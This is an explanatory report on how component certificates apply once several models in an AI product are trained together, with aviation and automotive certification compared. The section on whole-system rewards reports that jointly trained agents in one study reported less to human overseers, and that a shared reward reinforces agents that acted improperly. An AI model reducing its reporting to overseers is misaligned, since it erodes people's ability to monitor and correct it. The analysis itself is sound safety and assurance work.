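# Certifying AI systems built from several models when the models are trained together

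## Certificates, composed systems and joint training

Many AI products contain several models. A driving system may use one model to find pedestrians in camera images and another to choose the car's path, and a chatbot that accepts photographs may pair a model that encodes images with one that writes text. A component is a separately built element with its own inputs, outputs and supplier. A composed system is a product in which the outputs of some components feed others, and the integrator is the organisation that joins the components and is responsible for the whole. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, draw such a system as a graph in which each point is a model, each arrow carries one model's output into another, and a model is upstream of every model its output eventually reaches.

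Components often arrive with test results or a formal approval. The integrator may then train them further as one system, because components that adapt to each other tend to perform better together. This joint training changes the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) of one or more components based on the performance of the whole system. Afterwards, the supplier's results may describe a model that the product no longer contains. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) point out in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* that integrators may bear responsibility for a system's failures while having little control over the technology they bought. The same review cites a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system.

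### Products trained this way

In 2021 Wu and colleagues could still treat separate training as the normal case. A customer might be unable to alter a cloud provider's model, two models might run in incompatible software, and one might need retraining every few hours while another took months. Those obstacles remain in some systems, but at least four kinds of product now use joint training.

Image-and-language models are the clearest case of joint training. According to *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026), developers build most current ones by updating an image encoder and a language model together. In driving, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts exchange learned embeddings (lists of numbers whose meaning emerges in training) and are trained end to end through them. Waymo also keeps a separate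 onboard layer that checks each proposed trajectory. For robots, the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes joint training on robot data and on images with text. The images and text are included because learning to predict movements would otherwise erode the vision-language part's existing abilities. Groups of language-model agents are the newest kind of jointly trained system. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports preliminary work on a team mode in which a lead agent creates teammates and delegates tasks to them, with training that rewards the team's result.

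### What a certificate covers

A certificate is a documented finding, based on stated evidence, that one version of a component has a stated property under stated conditions. It may be a regulator's approval or a vendor's signed test report.

In this hypothetical example, Vendor A sells a pedestrian detector and certifies that it misses at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrian encounters in daylight within 50 metres. Vendor B sells a planner, which turns the detector's output into a path for the car, and certifies that it fails at most 1 in 2,000 times when its input lies in the tested range. Integrator C buys both and puts them in a car.

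Vendor A's certificate applies to a baseline version of the detector, which consists of one exact set of parameters and the settings that affect the output, such as the confidence level above which the detector reports a pedestrian. If C changes the parameters, the finding remains true of the baseline version, but C is no longer using that version. The new version may be better or worse, and Vendor A's tests cannot show which.

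A change in the property being certified is easier to overlook, because the detector stays the same and only the claim about it changes. Missing 1 in 1,000 encounters is different from missing 1 in 1,000 video frames, because one encounter spans many frames. Neither rate counts false alarms. C's customers probably want to know how often the car hits someone, which is a third property and describes the whole car.

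The certificate applies only under its stated conditions. It does not apply at night or at 70 metres, but this does not make it wrong, and it applies again when the car returns to daylight and short range. A certificate can also lose its supporting evidence, for example if Vendor A discovers that its test recordings had leaked into the detector's training data. The detector has not changed and may well meet the limit, but Vendor A no longer has grounds for saying so.

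C can combine the two certificates when both baseline versions are in place. If every encounter falls within Vendor A's conditions, and every successful detection gives the planner an input in its tested range, the chance of a failure in an encounter is at most 1/1,000 + 1/2,000, or 1.5 in 1,000. Both conditions are necessary. For example, a detector can register a pedestrian but pass on a position outside the planner's tested range. The bound also requires both vendors to have measured failures per encounter. Under these conditions, C has a bound for the whole product before any further training begins.

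### One loss for two components

C now trains the detector and the planner together on a driving score. Write x for the camera images, a for the detector's parameters and b for the planner's. The detector computes f1(x; a), a list of pedestrians and their positions. The planner takes that list and produces a path, so the system computes

f2(f1(x; a); b).

C compares the path with a desired one, y, and turns the gap into a number. The average of that number over many driving situations is the loss, where a lower loss means a better driving score:

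L(a, b) = average of ℓ(f2(f1(x; a); b), y).

Training repeats one small step many times: compute which change to a and b would lower L, and move both a little that way. For the detector, the computation has to run backwards through the planner:

∂L/∂a = average of (∂ℓ/∂f2) · (∂f2/∂f1) · (∂f1/∂a).

From right to left, the factors measure how the detector's output responds to its parameters, how the path responds to the detector's output, and how the loss responds to the path. The middle factor determines what the detector learns. If a pedestrian is standing well back on the far pavement, for example, the car might take the same path whether or not the detector reports her. Detecting her then has no effect on L, so the detector can lose the ability to detect her during training without increasing L. Vendor A's certificate counts this miss the same as any other.

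Nothing in the loss L protects the certified property. The share of encounters that the detector misses depends only on a. C could measure this share, but L has no term for it and C has set no limit on it, so each training step moves in whatever direction lowers L. The miss rate may fall, stay the same or rise.

Averaging can easily hide a rise in the detector's miss rate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that C scores the system on 1,000,000 driving situations, of which 10,000 are pedestrian encounters within Vendor A's conditions. At the certified limit, the detector misses 10 of them. Each miss subtracts 100 points, and joint training makes driving smoother in the other 990,000 situations, which adds 0.01 points in each, or 9,900 in all. If misses triple to 30, the extra 20 subtract 2,000 points, and the total still rises by 7,900. The total stays above its original level until there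 are 99 extra misses, when the detector misses about 1 encounter in 92.

The meaning of the detector's output can change without changing the loss L. The interface, which is the agreed form, meaning and range of what one component passes to another, here includes distances in metres. If the detector drifts until it reports every distance 20% too long, and the planner drifts until it divides every distance by 1.2, the errors cancel and the car drives exactly as before. The same holds for any reversible recoding T that the detector applies and the planner undoes, since f2(T⁻¹(T(f1(x)))) equals f2(f1(x)). L therefore has the same value for the original pair and every recoded pair, provided both components can represent their half of the recoding. The baseline planner, connected to the drifted detector, would place a pedestrian who is really 45 metres away at 54 metres.

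Real training objectives often have more terms than this one. The driving system in *BeyondSight* (2026) trains perception, motion prediction and planning together on a sum of six losses, two of which score detection directly. Those two losses should help the detector keep finding road users, but they don't put a limit on how many it misses. The sum can fall while one of its terms rises, and a detection loss averaged over training scenes is not the same as a miss rate in daylight within 50 metres.

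### Which components the training changes

Whether a certificate remains valid depends first on which parameters the integrator allows to change. A component is frozen if the integrator holds its parameters fixed while training others. Two components give four cases, since each can be either frozen or trained.

| What C trains | Vendor A's certificate (detector, upstream) | Vendor B's certificate (planner, downstream) |
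|---|---|---|
| Neither: all components frozen | Version intact; C checks the conditions | Version intact; C checks that inputs lie in the tested range |
| Only the planner | Version intact; C checks the conditions | Version changed; the evidence describes the old planner |
| Only the detector | Version changed; the evidence describes the old detector | Version intact, but the inputs now come from a changed detector |
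| Both | Version changed | Version changed, and the inputs have changed too |

Lee and colleagues show that combining models can yield a new product even when all of them are frozen. They froze the image encoder from one developer's model, Kimi K2.6, and another developer's language model, GLM-5.2, then trained a projector to translate image features into a form the language model can take in. The projector has 50 million parameters, compared with the language model's 743 billion. Both original components keep their baseline versions, but the projector is a third component that no supplier has certified.

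In its second training stage, *PerlAD* (2026) freezes the perception model of a driving system and trains the downstream planner, partly by imitation of recorded driving and partly by reinforcement learning. *ConvCue* (2026) starts with the opposite arrangement, training a visual encoder to work with a frozen language model downstream. Agent products can also train only the upstream part. In the agent mode of Kimi, the model family of the Chinese company Moonshot, training updates an orchestrator that splits up the work, while the subagents that receive the tasks stay frozen. A frozen subagent then gets its tasks from a changed orchestrator, just as Vendor B's planner gets its inputs from a changed detector, and an unchanged component can fail on new inputs.

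Many products pass through more than one case. ConvCue's developers unfreeze the language model in their second training stage. The robot recipe in *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) keeps the vision-language part frozen for 113,400 training steps, then trains the full model for 75,000 steps and for another 75,000 on the developers' own data. Anyone who read only about the first stage would conclude that the vision-language part was still the baseline version. An integrator that says it froze a component should therefore specify the stages in which it did so.

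The word "frozen" can also mislead when only part of an agent is frozen. In *NeuroMAS* (2026), a system of several language-model agents, all agents share a frozen base model, but each has its own adapter, a small set of added parameters that training changes. The certified version of each agent has to include its adapter, because the adapter affects every output.

A model can keep changing even when another model's training signal is blocked from reaching it. *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (Hancock, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies driving and robot systems in which a vision-language model feeds an "action expert" that produces the movements. With coupling, the expert's loss updates both parts. With insulation, data still flows forward to the expert, but the expert's loss no longer reaches the vision-language model. That model still learns from its own targets, such as answers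 to questions about images, so its parameters move away from the baseline version under both arrangements. Developers have a strong incentive to use coupling. When the researchers trained both parts together from the start, it raised progress along the route in simulated driving by about 17% or 40%, depending on what else the vision-language model was learning.

### Training on a reward for the whole system

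The backward computation needs every component to respond smoothly to small changes. Text passed between language models does not, so developers of agent groups use reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task and receives a reward for the result, and training makes the outputs that led to high rewards more likely. In the simplest version, NeuroMAS, every agent receives the same final reward, and training adjusts each agent's trainable parameters according to the probability the agent had assigned to its own output.

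Like a training loss, a reward can leave out the property that was certified. DeepSeek's team reward combines task performance, a bonus for collaboration and a penalty for delay. If a supplier had certified that an agent never deletes files without permission, none of those terms would reflect a breach unless it spoiled the task. A shared reward also gives little information about individual agents. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained organisations of up to nine agents with one collective reward and no estimate of each agent's contribution, so an agent that acted improperly in a successful run gets the same reinforcement as the others. In their tests, agents continued to refuse harmful actions, but reporting to human overseers declined in two of three scenarios.

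Avalon-M1's agents all share one set of parameters and differ only in their instructions and in what they have read. *Dr. MAS* (2026) treats this as one of two standard designs. In the other, each agent has its own parameters. The two middle rows of the table don't apply when parameters are shared, because an integrator cannot train the planner agent and freeze the checker agent if they are the same model. Training either agent also changes the other, so a certificate for either role no longer matches the version in use.

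### What Integrator C knows after training

C trained both components together, and the driving score improved. Vendor A's finding still holds for the detector it tested, and Vendor B's for the planner it tested, but the car now uses new versions of both. The bound of 1.5 failures in 1,000 encounters is no longer justified, because C calculated it from two rates that nobody has measured on the new versions.

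C's better score is evidence that the detector hasn't stopped finding pedestrians altogether, since that would almost certainly have lowered the score. It rules out little else, because in the invented tally above the score kept rising until the miss rate was nearly eleven times the certified limit. Davis and colleagues list several conditions that aerospace audits apply, one of which is that evidence must come from the same level as the requirement it supports. C's score doesn't meet this condition, because it measures the whole car and "at most 1 in 1,000 missed" is a claim about one component. C's older designs do have a detector that can be tested. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the industry began with specialised modules, including one for pedestrian detection, and how Waymo has since consolidated into fewer, larger models.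 When the parts exchange only learned embeddings, an auditor may have to build a way to extract pedestrian detections before counting how many pedestrians the system misses.

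## How aviation accepts components before the aircraft is approved

Aircraft makers also buy components that already have approvals, and aviation authorities have detailed guidance on how much those approvals count for in a particular aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issue type certificates for the designs of complete aircraft, engines and propellers, and supplemental type certificates for later modifications, but neither issues a type certificate for a flight computer or a piece of software.

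The maker of a flight computer can get a lesser approval, called a technical standard order authorisation, by showing that the equipment meets a published minimum standard for its kind. The authorisation does not permit anyone to install the equipment. The company seeking approval for the aircraft, which both authorities call the applicant, must still show that the equipment works as intended in that aircraft. Vibration differs between a helicopter and an aeroplane, for example, and a failure that is a nuisance in one cockpit may be dangerous in another. EASA's *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018) states that an authorisation "does not by itself ensure" that a computing platform is technically adequate for the system around it.

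### Several functions on one computer

Aircraft makers traditionally gave each function its own box of electronics. In integrated modular avionics (IMA), several functions share one computing platform, which consists of hardware, an operating system and supporting software. Different companies may supply the platform and the applications that run on it.

In a hypothetical example, Supplier P makes a computing module, Supplier Q writes software that measures fuel, and Supplier R writes software that controls cabin pressure. P wants to sell the same module to several aircraft makers without going through all its evidence again each time. Q and R want to test their software separately. An aircraft maker wants to add R's software later without retesting Q's. All four therefore want credit for finished work before anyone approves the aircraft.

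Sharing a computer also creates new ways to fail. EASA lists several, including faults that disable more than one function and design errors shared by several identical modules. Another resembles Integrator C's problem with its detector and planner. Even if each supplier has verified its own part, nobody may know whether the system will behave as intended when the parts run together.

Both authorities want evidence that functions on a shared computer are as independent as they would be in separate boxes. Much of this evidence concerns partitioning, the use of design measures enforced from outside the components to stop one from altering another except through the interface. For example, the operating system might give the fuel software a fixed area of memory and a fixed share of processor time, and stop it from exceeding either. If the partitions work, the platform can be "composable", meaning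 that adding an application does not invalidate any requirement already verified for the others. The aircraft maker can then add R's software and keep Q's test results.

### The six tasks

Aviation grants credit for components step by step before the aircraft is approved, a practice called incremental acceptance. It is set out in DO-297, a standard that the US standards body RTCA published in 2005. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, published an equivalent text, ED-124, in 2007. The US and European aviation authorities both recognise the standard as one way, though not the only way, to show compliance. The FAA does so in its advisory circular *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval* (2013), numbered AC 20-170.

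Task 1 is acceptance of the module. P submits a plan, the module's requirements, an index that identifies the exact version, and evidence that the module meets its requirements, including those for partitioning. P also defines the module's usage domain, an exhaustive list of the conditions its users must respect. If the FAA accepts the module, an aircraft maker can use it without examining P's compliance data in detail. The aircraft maker must still show that it uses the module within the usage domain.

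Task 2 is acceptance of an application. Q documents how much memory and processor time the fuel software needs, and shows that the software stays within the module's usage domain and meets DO-178, the standard for airborne software. The credit covers the fuel software on that module. Under the FAA's circular, Q can't get this credit until the FAA has accepted the module. Whoever integrates the system still has to show that the fuel software works alongside everything else on the computer.

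Task 3 covers the complete IMA system. Suppose that Q's software and R's software each need up to 60% of the processor's time. Each passes Task 2 alone, but together they could need up to 120%. The integrator must therefore show that all the applications together fit the usage domain and that the platform's settings give each one the resources requested for it. The integrator submits a certification plan for the system, a plan for validation and verification, and the results. It may test the applications one at a time if it can rely on properties of the platform such as partitioning. Acceptance applies only to this aircraft, and the applicant must still show that the system works when installed.

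In Task 4, the applicant connects the system to the aircraft's sensors, controls and wiring, and shows that the installed functions meet the airworthiness rules. The result contributes to approval of the aircraft. EASA says this task differs little from the same work on an aircraft with separate boxes. The FAA requires acceptance at all four stages before it approves an installation.

Task 5 deals with changes. If Q revises the fuel software, the companies involved carry out a change impact analysis, a documented procedure for deciding what the change affects and which evidence they must produce again. Q submits data on the change and can gain acceptance for the new version. The integrator puts that version into the system and repeats the necessary checks, including regression tests, which check that what worked before still works. Because one company's change may affect another company's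 work, EASA and the FAA's current draft guidance both call for agreements on how suppliers tell each other about changes.

Task 6 is reuse. A second aircraft maker can propose P's unchanged module for its own project by submitting the earlier evidence and showing that the new use falls within the module's limits. It may then avoid a second review of P's data, but it has to complete Tasks 3 and 4 for its own aircraft.

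### Acceptance letters and what ends them

The FAA records acceptance of a module or application in a letter, which is optional. The supplier, the integrator or the applicant may ask for one, but only as part of an actual aircraft or engine project. The FAA normally issues the letter after that project is complete, but it may issue one earlier for parts that don't depend on a particular installation, such as an operating system. It never issues one for a whole integrated modular avionics (IMA) system or its installation.

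A data sheet accompanies the letter and lists the developer's assumptions, the usage domain, the interface specifications, known limitations, and the work an integrator must still do to reach full compliance. The FAA wants the assumptions in enough detail for a later project to apply them. Vendor A's claim about pedestrians "in daylight within 50 metres" serves the same purpose as a usage domain, but a usage domain is supposed to be exhaustive and Vendor A gives only two conditions.

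The letter applies to one exact configuration. If the component changes "in any manner", the original letter is no longer valid, even if the change improves the component. The supplier can apply for a new letter through Task 5.

The FAA may also cancel the letter for an unchanged component if the component contributed to an accident, or if someone discovers that the developer worked from wrong or incomplete requirements that could reduce safety. New projects then cannot reuse that version until the supplier has dealt with the problem. Cancellation does not ground aircraft that already carry the component. To ground them, the FAA would issue a separate order called an airworthiness directive.

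Even with a valid letter, a component can be reused only if it is unchanged, the new use respects the letter's limitations, and the FAA engineer on the new project has no concerns. The integrator must also document that it found no safety, installation, operational, functional or performance problems. If the FAA has a specific concern that nothing else resolves, it can ask to see the old compliance data again.

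The conditions for software are particularly strict. Accepted software must run on the same target hardware and serve the same operational purpose as before. A processor from the same family does not automatically count as the same hardware. If the hardware differs, the applicant must ensure compliance with all the objectives of DO-297 and of DO-178B, the version of the software standard that the circular cites. For environmental tests, by contrast, the integrator may justify a difference in, say, vibration or temperature, and must repeat that part of the testing only if it has no adequate justification.

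### Reusable software and the data a supplier owes

The FAA has a separate circular for reusable software components, AC 20-148, which its *Software & Airborne Electronic Hardware* page still listed in May 2024. A component accepted under the circular receives credit for meeting the objectives of DO-178B fully or in part. Partial credit matters because some objectives depend on the finished system. The supplier can complete the work that doesn't depend on the aircraft and specify what remains for the buyer.

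AC 20-148 sets out what each company does and what data the software developer supplies. The FAA's 2013 circular applies all of AC 20-148 to software inside IMA components except the chapter on acceptance letters, since IMA components have their own letters. According to the circular, an integrator will probably need more data than the letter contains. A supplier that doesn't want to give its files to another company may place its data and software in escrow.

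Under DO-297, a developer should also plan for reuse when first developing a component and include it in the certification plan. A component that was not developed for reuse and has no signed letter counts as newly developed, even if it has flown for years.

### Europe's version and the FAA's draft

EASA accepts most of DO-297 but rejects the acceptance letters, including those for reusable software. It certifies a particular aircraft design, a change to that design, or equipment with a European technical standard order authorisation. Credit from one aircraft's certification cannot formally transfer to another, and only the equipment authorisation gives formal credit.

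A European applicant can still reuse old evidence, but takes responsibility for doing so. The applicant reviews the evidence, shows that it suits the new project, and may agree with EASA to reduce some of the work, such as reviews of how the supplier developed and verified the software. When there is an authorisation, its holder is responsible for what it covers, and the applicant is responsible for integration and installation.

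The FAA is moving towards the European arrangement. According to ARSA (2026), the US association of aircraft repair stations, the agency issued a draft replacement for its 2013 circular on 4 May 2026 and took comments until 29 May. The 2013 circular remains the FAA's guidance until a final replacement takes effect. The FAA's draft, AC 20-170A, *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, follows EASA's text closely, has no chapter on acceptance letters, and does not list AC 20-148 among its related circulars. As in Europe, formal credit would come from two kinds of authorisation, one for platforms and modules and one for platforms with applications installed.

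| What has the authorisation | Credit towards DO-297 | What the applicant must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Platform or module alone | Task 1 | Tasks 2, 3 and 4 |
| Platform with applications, open to further development | Task 1, and Task 2 for applications that the new work does not affect | Task 2 for new or modified applications; Tasks 3 and 4; show that the equipment meets the system's safety requirements |
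| Platform with applications, closed to further development | Tasks 1, 2 and 3 | Show that the equipment suits the system and the aircraft |

In every row, the applicant also has to justify how far the credit extends. The difference between open and closed equipment is relevant to joint training because closed equipment, which nobody can develop further, gets the most credit. An applicant that adds an application to open equipment must show that the addition has not impaired partitioning, resource allocation or fault monitoring. The applicant keeps less of the original credit as it changes more of the equipment.

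### Machine-learned components

DO-297 and the software standards beneath it describe components that people design. In conventional airborne software, an engineer can trace each piece of source code to a requirement. Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE has worked on what to do when no such trace exists. Its 2025 presentation to an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, explains that training produces a low-level design that nobody can trace directly to functional needs. The committee's draft standard therefore relies more on requirements for data, for the development process and for measured performance. It treats a learned model's safety as performance at agreed thresholds, much like the limit of 1 miss in 1,000 in Vendor A's certificate.

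The first issue of the standard covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and only when the training is done offline, before the model enters service. Aviation assigns each function a level from A to E according to how serious its failure would be, with A the most serious. Developers cannot use the draft for levels A and B, which include functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

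The committee originally aimed to publish ED-324 in June 2026. In late 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. A study of what the standard would need for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

EASA has developed its own approach, centred on what it calls learning assurance, which the second issue of its AI concept paper treats as a foundation for the trustworthy use of AI in aviation. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements leading down one side to the finished product and tests leading back up the other. For machine learning, EASA uses a W. The first V runs from requirements and data through training to checks on the trained model. The second covers converting the model for the aircraft's computer and checking the converted version. The second set of checks is necessary because conversion can alter the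 model's behaviour, for example if the onboard computer stores the parameters with fewer digits.

EASA is now turning this work into rules. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, responds to the EU's AI Act and contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, by Avionics and Testing Innovations, describes the proposal as technical guidance for industry in line with the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not published its responses by September. EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. It has also released for comment a third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation. In the US, the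 FAA's draft circular on IMA lists no machine-learning standard among its supporting documents.

Whether these texts permit training after acceptance depends on whether the result goes straight into service or the supplier submits it for acceptance as a new version. The SAE and EUROCAE draft excludes models that keep learning in service. It treats a deployed model as software, and a particular version either qualifies or does not. A supplier can still train a new version on the ground, because it may always change a component and seek acceptance again. The third issue of EASA's concept paper adds reinforcement learning, but this doesn't settle whether training may continue in service, because developers can use the technique before or after a model enters service. None of the IMA guidance automatically extends an old acceptance to a retrained version.

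Joint training on the ground could fall within the scope of the SAE and EUROCAE draft. Integrator C's training could qualify because it was supervised, comparing the car's path with a desired one, and finished before the car went into service. PerlAD's second training stage would fall outside the scope because it uses reinforcement learning, and so would training language-model agents with team rewards.

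The draft's unit of approval, the "machine learning constituent", also suits joint training in one respect. It is a bounded set of one or more models and their data processing, assured as a single entity. An integrator in C's position could draw the boundary around both the detector and the planner and set requirements for the pair, without claiming that either model is still the one its vendor tested. Vendor A's certificate would then be of little use, because the evidence would have to describe the jointly trained pair.

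### What carries over to jointly trained models

Aviation's strict rules about versions apply to C's car almost unchanged. Both authorities treat configuration data, the adjustable values that affect how software behaves, like the rest of the software. A model's parameters affect behavior much more than most configuration files do, so it would be odd to treat them more leniently. Even a small training step would then end the detector's acceptance if it changed the detector's parameters.

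The six tasks also give C a sensible order of work, which depends on what it trained:

- If C trained only the planner, the detector is an unchanged component and C can treat it as a case of reuse under Task 6. The planner needs a change impact analysis and new evidence under Task 5.
- If C trained only the detector, the roles are reversed, and C must also check that the new detector's output stays within the planner's usage domain. This is the kind of check that Task 3 requires.
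- If C trained both, it has two changed components and no accepted version of either to reuse. The vendors' requirements and test methods are still useful, but C has to produce new results with them.

In all three cases C must test the whole car again, and it remains responsible for the result, as an aircraft applicant would.

Version control in the finished product is also worth copying. An IMA system may contain many components in several approved versions, and some combinations are not approved for flight. The FAA strongly recommends that the aircraft itself detect an invalid combination and prevent departure until someone corrects it. Jointly trained models need such a check at least as much. If C's planner has learned to correct for a drift in the detector's distances, an update that restores only the baseline planner would make the car misjudge where pedestrians are. An automatic version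 check would catch the mismatch before the car moved.

EASA asks for evidence that a development tool is reliable if the tool could introduce an error into the system and nobody has another way to detect it. C's training software could introduce an error because it produces the parameters that go into the car. C has another way to find errors if it tests the new detector separately. If it checks only the driving score, it is relying on the training software to preserve the detector's miss rate, which the loss doesn't include.

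Partitioning transfers much less well to jointly trained models. It keeps the fuel software from overwriting the cabin-pressure software's memory while both run. In joint training, the planner influences the detector earlier, through the training signal, while C is still producing the parameters. Even if C put the two models on separate computers with perfect partitions between them, joint training would still have changed both.

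Composability has a related limit, even for ordinary software. EASA and the FAA's draft both say that IMA allows a high level of independence between applications "except for possible functional coupling", where one application depends on what another does. The fuel and cabin-pressure software may not depend on each other, so the aircraft maker can add one and keep the evidence for the other. But a planner needs the detector to avoid pedestrians, so independence, the strongest argument for keeping old evidence, doesn't apply to this pair even when the models are trained separately. Joint training makes them more dependent by adapting each model to the other's errors.

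Change impact analysis also works best when the developer can say what changed. If Q edits one function in the fuel software, it can trace that function to its requirements, identify the affected tests and justify keeping the other results. After a training run, C can list every parameter that changed, but it can't say which ones are responsible for finding pedestrians at 45 metres and which for finding them at 10. It therefore has no comparable grounds for keeping the old results at either distance.

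## How the car industry reuses components built for an assumed vehicle

Car suppliers also want to develop a part once and sell it for many vehicles. ISO 26262, the industry's main safety standard for electrical and electronic systems, lets them develop a part for an assumed vehicle. The supplier writes down what it expects of the car around the part and designs the part to fit those assumptions, and the buyer checks whether the real car matches them. The standard's term for such a part is "safety element out of context". The standard has no equivalent of the FAA's acceptance letter, so reuse depends on the buyer's check.

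The element can't be a complete vehicle function, which ISO 26262 calls an item. As Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues explain in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, an item contains at least a sensor, a controller and an actuator. For example, automatic emergency braking is an item, and its camera is an element.

### From an assumed car to a real one

Suppose that Vendor A builds its pedestrian detector into a camera unit for emergency braking. The vendor has no particular car to design for, so it assumes one that uses emergency braking at speeds up to 50 km/h, starts to brake half a second after a detection, and then slows by 6 metres per second every second. From 50 km/h, such a car needs about 23 metres to stop.

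Vendor A then assumes the safety requirements that the camera would have to meet in the car. For example, the camera might have to report pedestrians within 50 metres and send a warning within a tenth of a second if the image freezes. ISO 26262 grades risk in four levels, with more rigorous development required at higher levels. A car maker sets the level by analysing the hazards of its own vehicle, but Vendor A has to guess it.

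From this point the work resembles development for a known car. Vendor A designs the hardware and software, tests them against the assumed requirements and keeps the evidence. The buyer also receives a safety manual. The *Best Practice Guideline* from the German industry association ZVEI defines this manual as a description of the constraints and activities that integration requires. The chip maker Microchip calls the conditions a buyer must verify "assumptions of use" in its *Abbreviations and Definitions*.

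Integrator C now analyses the hazards of its own car and compares the results with Vendor A's assumptions. C wants emergency braking to work at up to 80 km/h, where the same brakes need about 52 metres. Vendor A has no evidence beyond 50. According to the engineering company Embitel, a mismatch starts a change management procedure under Part 8 of ISO 26262, with an impact analysis and three possible results:

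- C accepts the difference because the car still meets its safety goals. That is impossible here, but it would be reasonable for an extra hundredth of a second of delay, which adds 14 centimetres to a stop from 50 km/h.
- C changes its own design. If it limits emergency braking to 70 km/h, the car needs about 41 metres.
- Vendor A changes the camera to see farther, and produces new evidence for the longer range.

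Šljivo and colleagues criticise ISO 26262 for listing the information an integrator needs without explaining how to record and check the assumptions. They propose pairing each guarantee about a component with the assumption about its surroundings that the guarantee depends on. "Strong" pairs must hold in every vehicle the component is meant for, and "weak" pairs only in some. Vendor A might give a strong guarantee that the camera detects a frozen image, and a weak one that it has a range of 50 metres if the buyer mounts it at a certain height. The researchers tried the method on software that positions the lifting arms of two construction machines.

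In this scheme, assumptions can concern only things outside the component. C could therefore train the detector, confirm every assumption in the safety manual, from the windscreen to the brakes, and still have a detector that misses more people than before.

### Components that are unsafe without being broken

ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken wire or a software bug. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed, such as a camera missing a pedestrian in low sun. It has developers look for the conditions that trigger these hazards and reduce the resulting risk. Joint training mainly creates risks of this second kind, since a retrained detector can find fewer pedestrians even when the hardware is sound.

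Learned perception also conflicts with ISO 26262's assumption that developers can specify every function completely. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would even be. They recommend partial specifications where possible. For example, a rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall could filter out some false alarms, although it couldn't recover a pedestrian the detector had missed. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) concludes that perception testing is in general incomplete because there is no complete specification to test against, but still considers the out-of-context workflow a possible way to organise developing a perception subsystem.

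In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles that adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning and is used alongside them. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that conventional code that prepares data for a model stays under ISO 26262, while the model falls under ISO/PAS 8800. Its case study, a model that estimates how much charge is left in a battery, could leave out ISO 21448 because it involved no complex sensors. Vendor A's camera would need all three standards.

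ISO/PAS 8800 separates integration from component testing. The contents list of *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) has separate headings for testing an AI component, for integrating and verifying the AI system, and for validating its safety. Good test results for the detector therefore complete only part of the work. Developers are also expected to revise their models. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the specification's lifecycle as iterative, with some safety requirements coming from weaknesses that appear in operation. If C's cars kept failing to detect people under umbrellas, C could write a requirement about umbrellas, collect suitable images and retrain the detector. The retrained detector would then have to go through component tests, integration and validation again.

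According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the specification assumes that developers have already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for each AI component. The same paper argues that nobody has done this for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but a person must take over on request. Without that translation, C can't tell whether a limit of 1 miss in 1,000 is strict enough. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines a further problem, a slow language model that could delay a car's steering, and finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete.

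UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, starts from the finished vehicle. The developer presents a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The standard doesn't prescribe a design or a passing score, so C could use it for a jointly trained system.

### What type approval examines

In Europe and many other places, a car maker needs an authority's approval for a type of vehicle before selling it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for fully automated vehicles, including some for the driving system's internal parts. The manufacturer must list every unit, explain what each one does, identify its hardware and software versions, and show how perception connects to decision-making. It must notify the authority of changes to individual sensing components. Tests must show how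 the system reacts to a fault in any single unit. For C, a tester might replace the camera's output with a false signal and see whether the car stops safely.

The performance requirements in these provisions apply to the driving system as a whole and don't set a minimum detection rate for the camera. At up to 60 km/h, for example, the system must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. The authority tests selected functions on a track and the car's overall behaviour in real traffic. A simulated fault shows how the car copes with a breakdown, but not how it copes with a detector that keeps running and misses three times as many people.

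Evidence about the detector is more likely to appear in the manufacturer's own safety argument, which the authority spot-checks. That argument must cover cases in which the system misinterprets its surroundings. If C's argument relies on the detector's miss rate, C needs evidence for that rate. C may have some choice about this. The regulation defines a unit as a combination of components treated as one for identification, analysis or replacement, so C could probably present a detector and planner on one computer as a single unit.

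A separate regulation, the UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), covers software updates and the system a manufacturer uses to manage them. The manufacturer must assess whether each update affects the existing type approval, even if a workshop installs it by cable, as the software company itemis explains in *UNECE R156*. An identification number shows which approved software a vehicle type has. In the example in UL Solutions' *Software Update Management Systems*, the number for steering software begins with RX79 because UN Regulation 79 covers steering.

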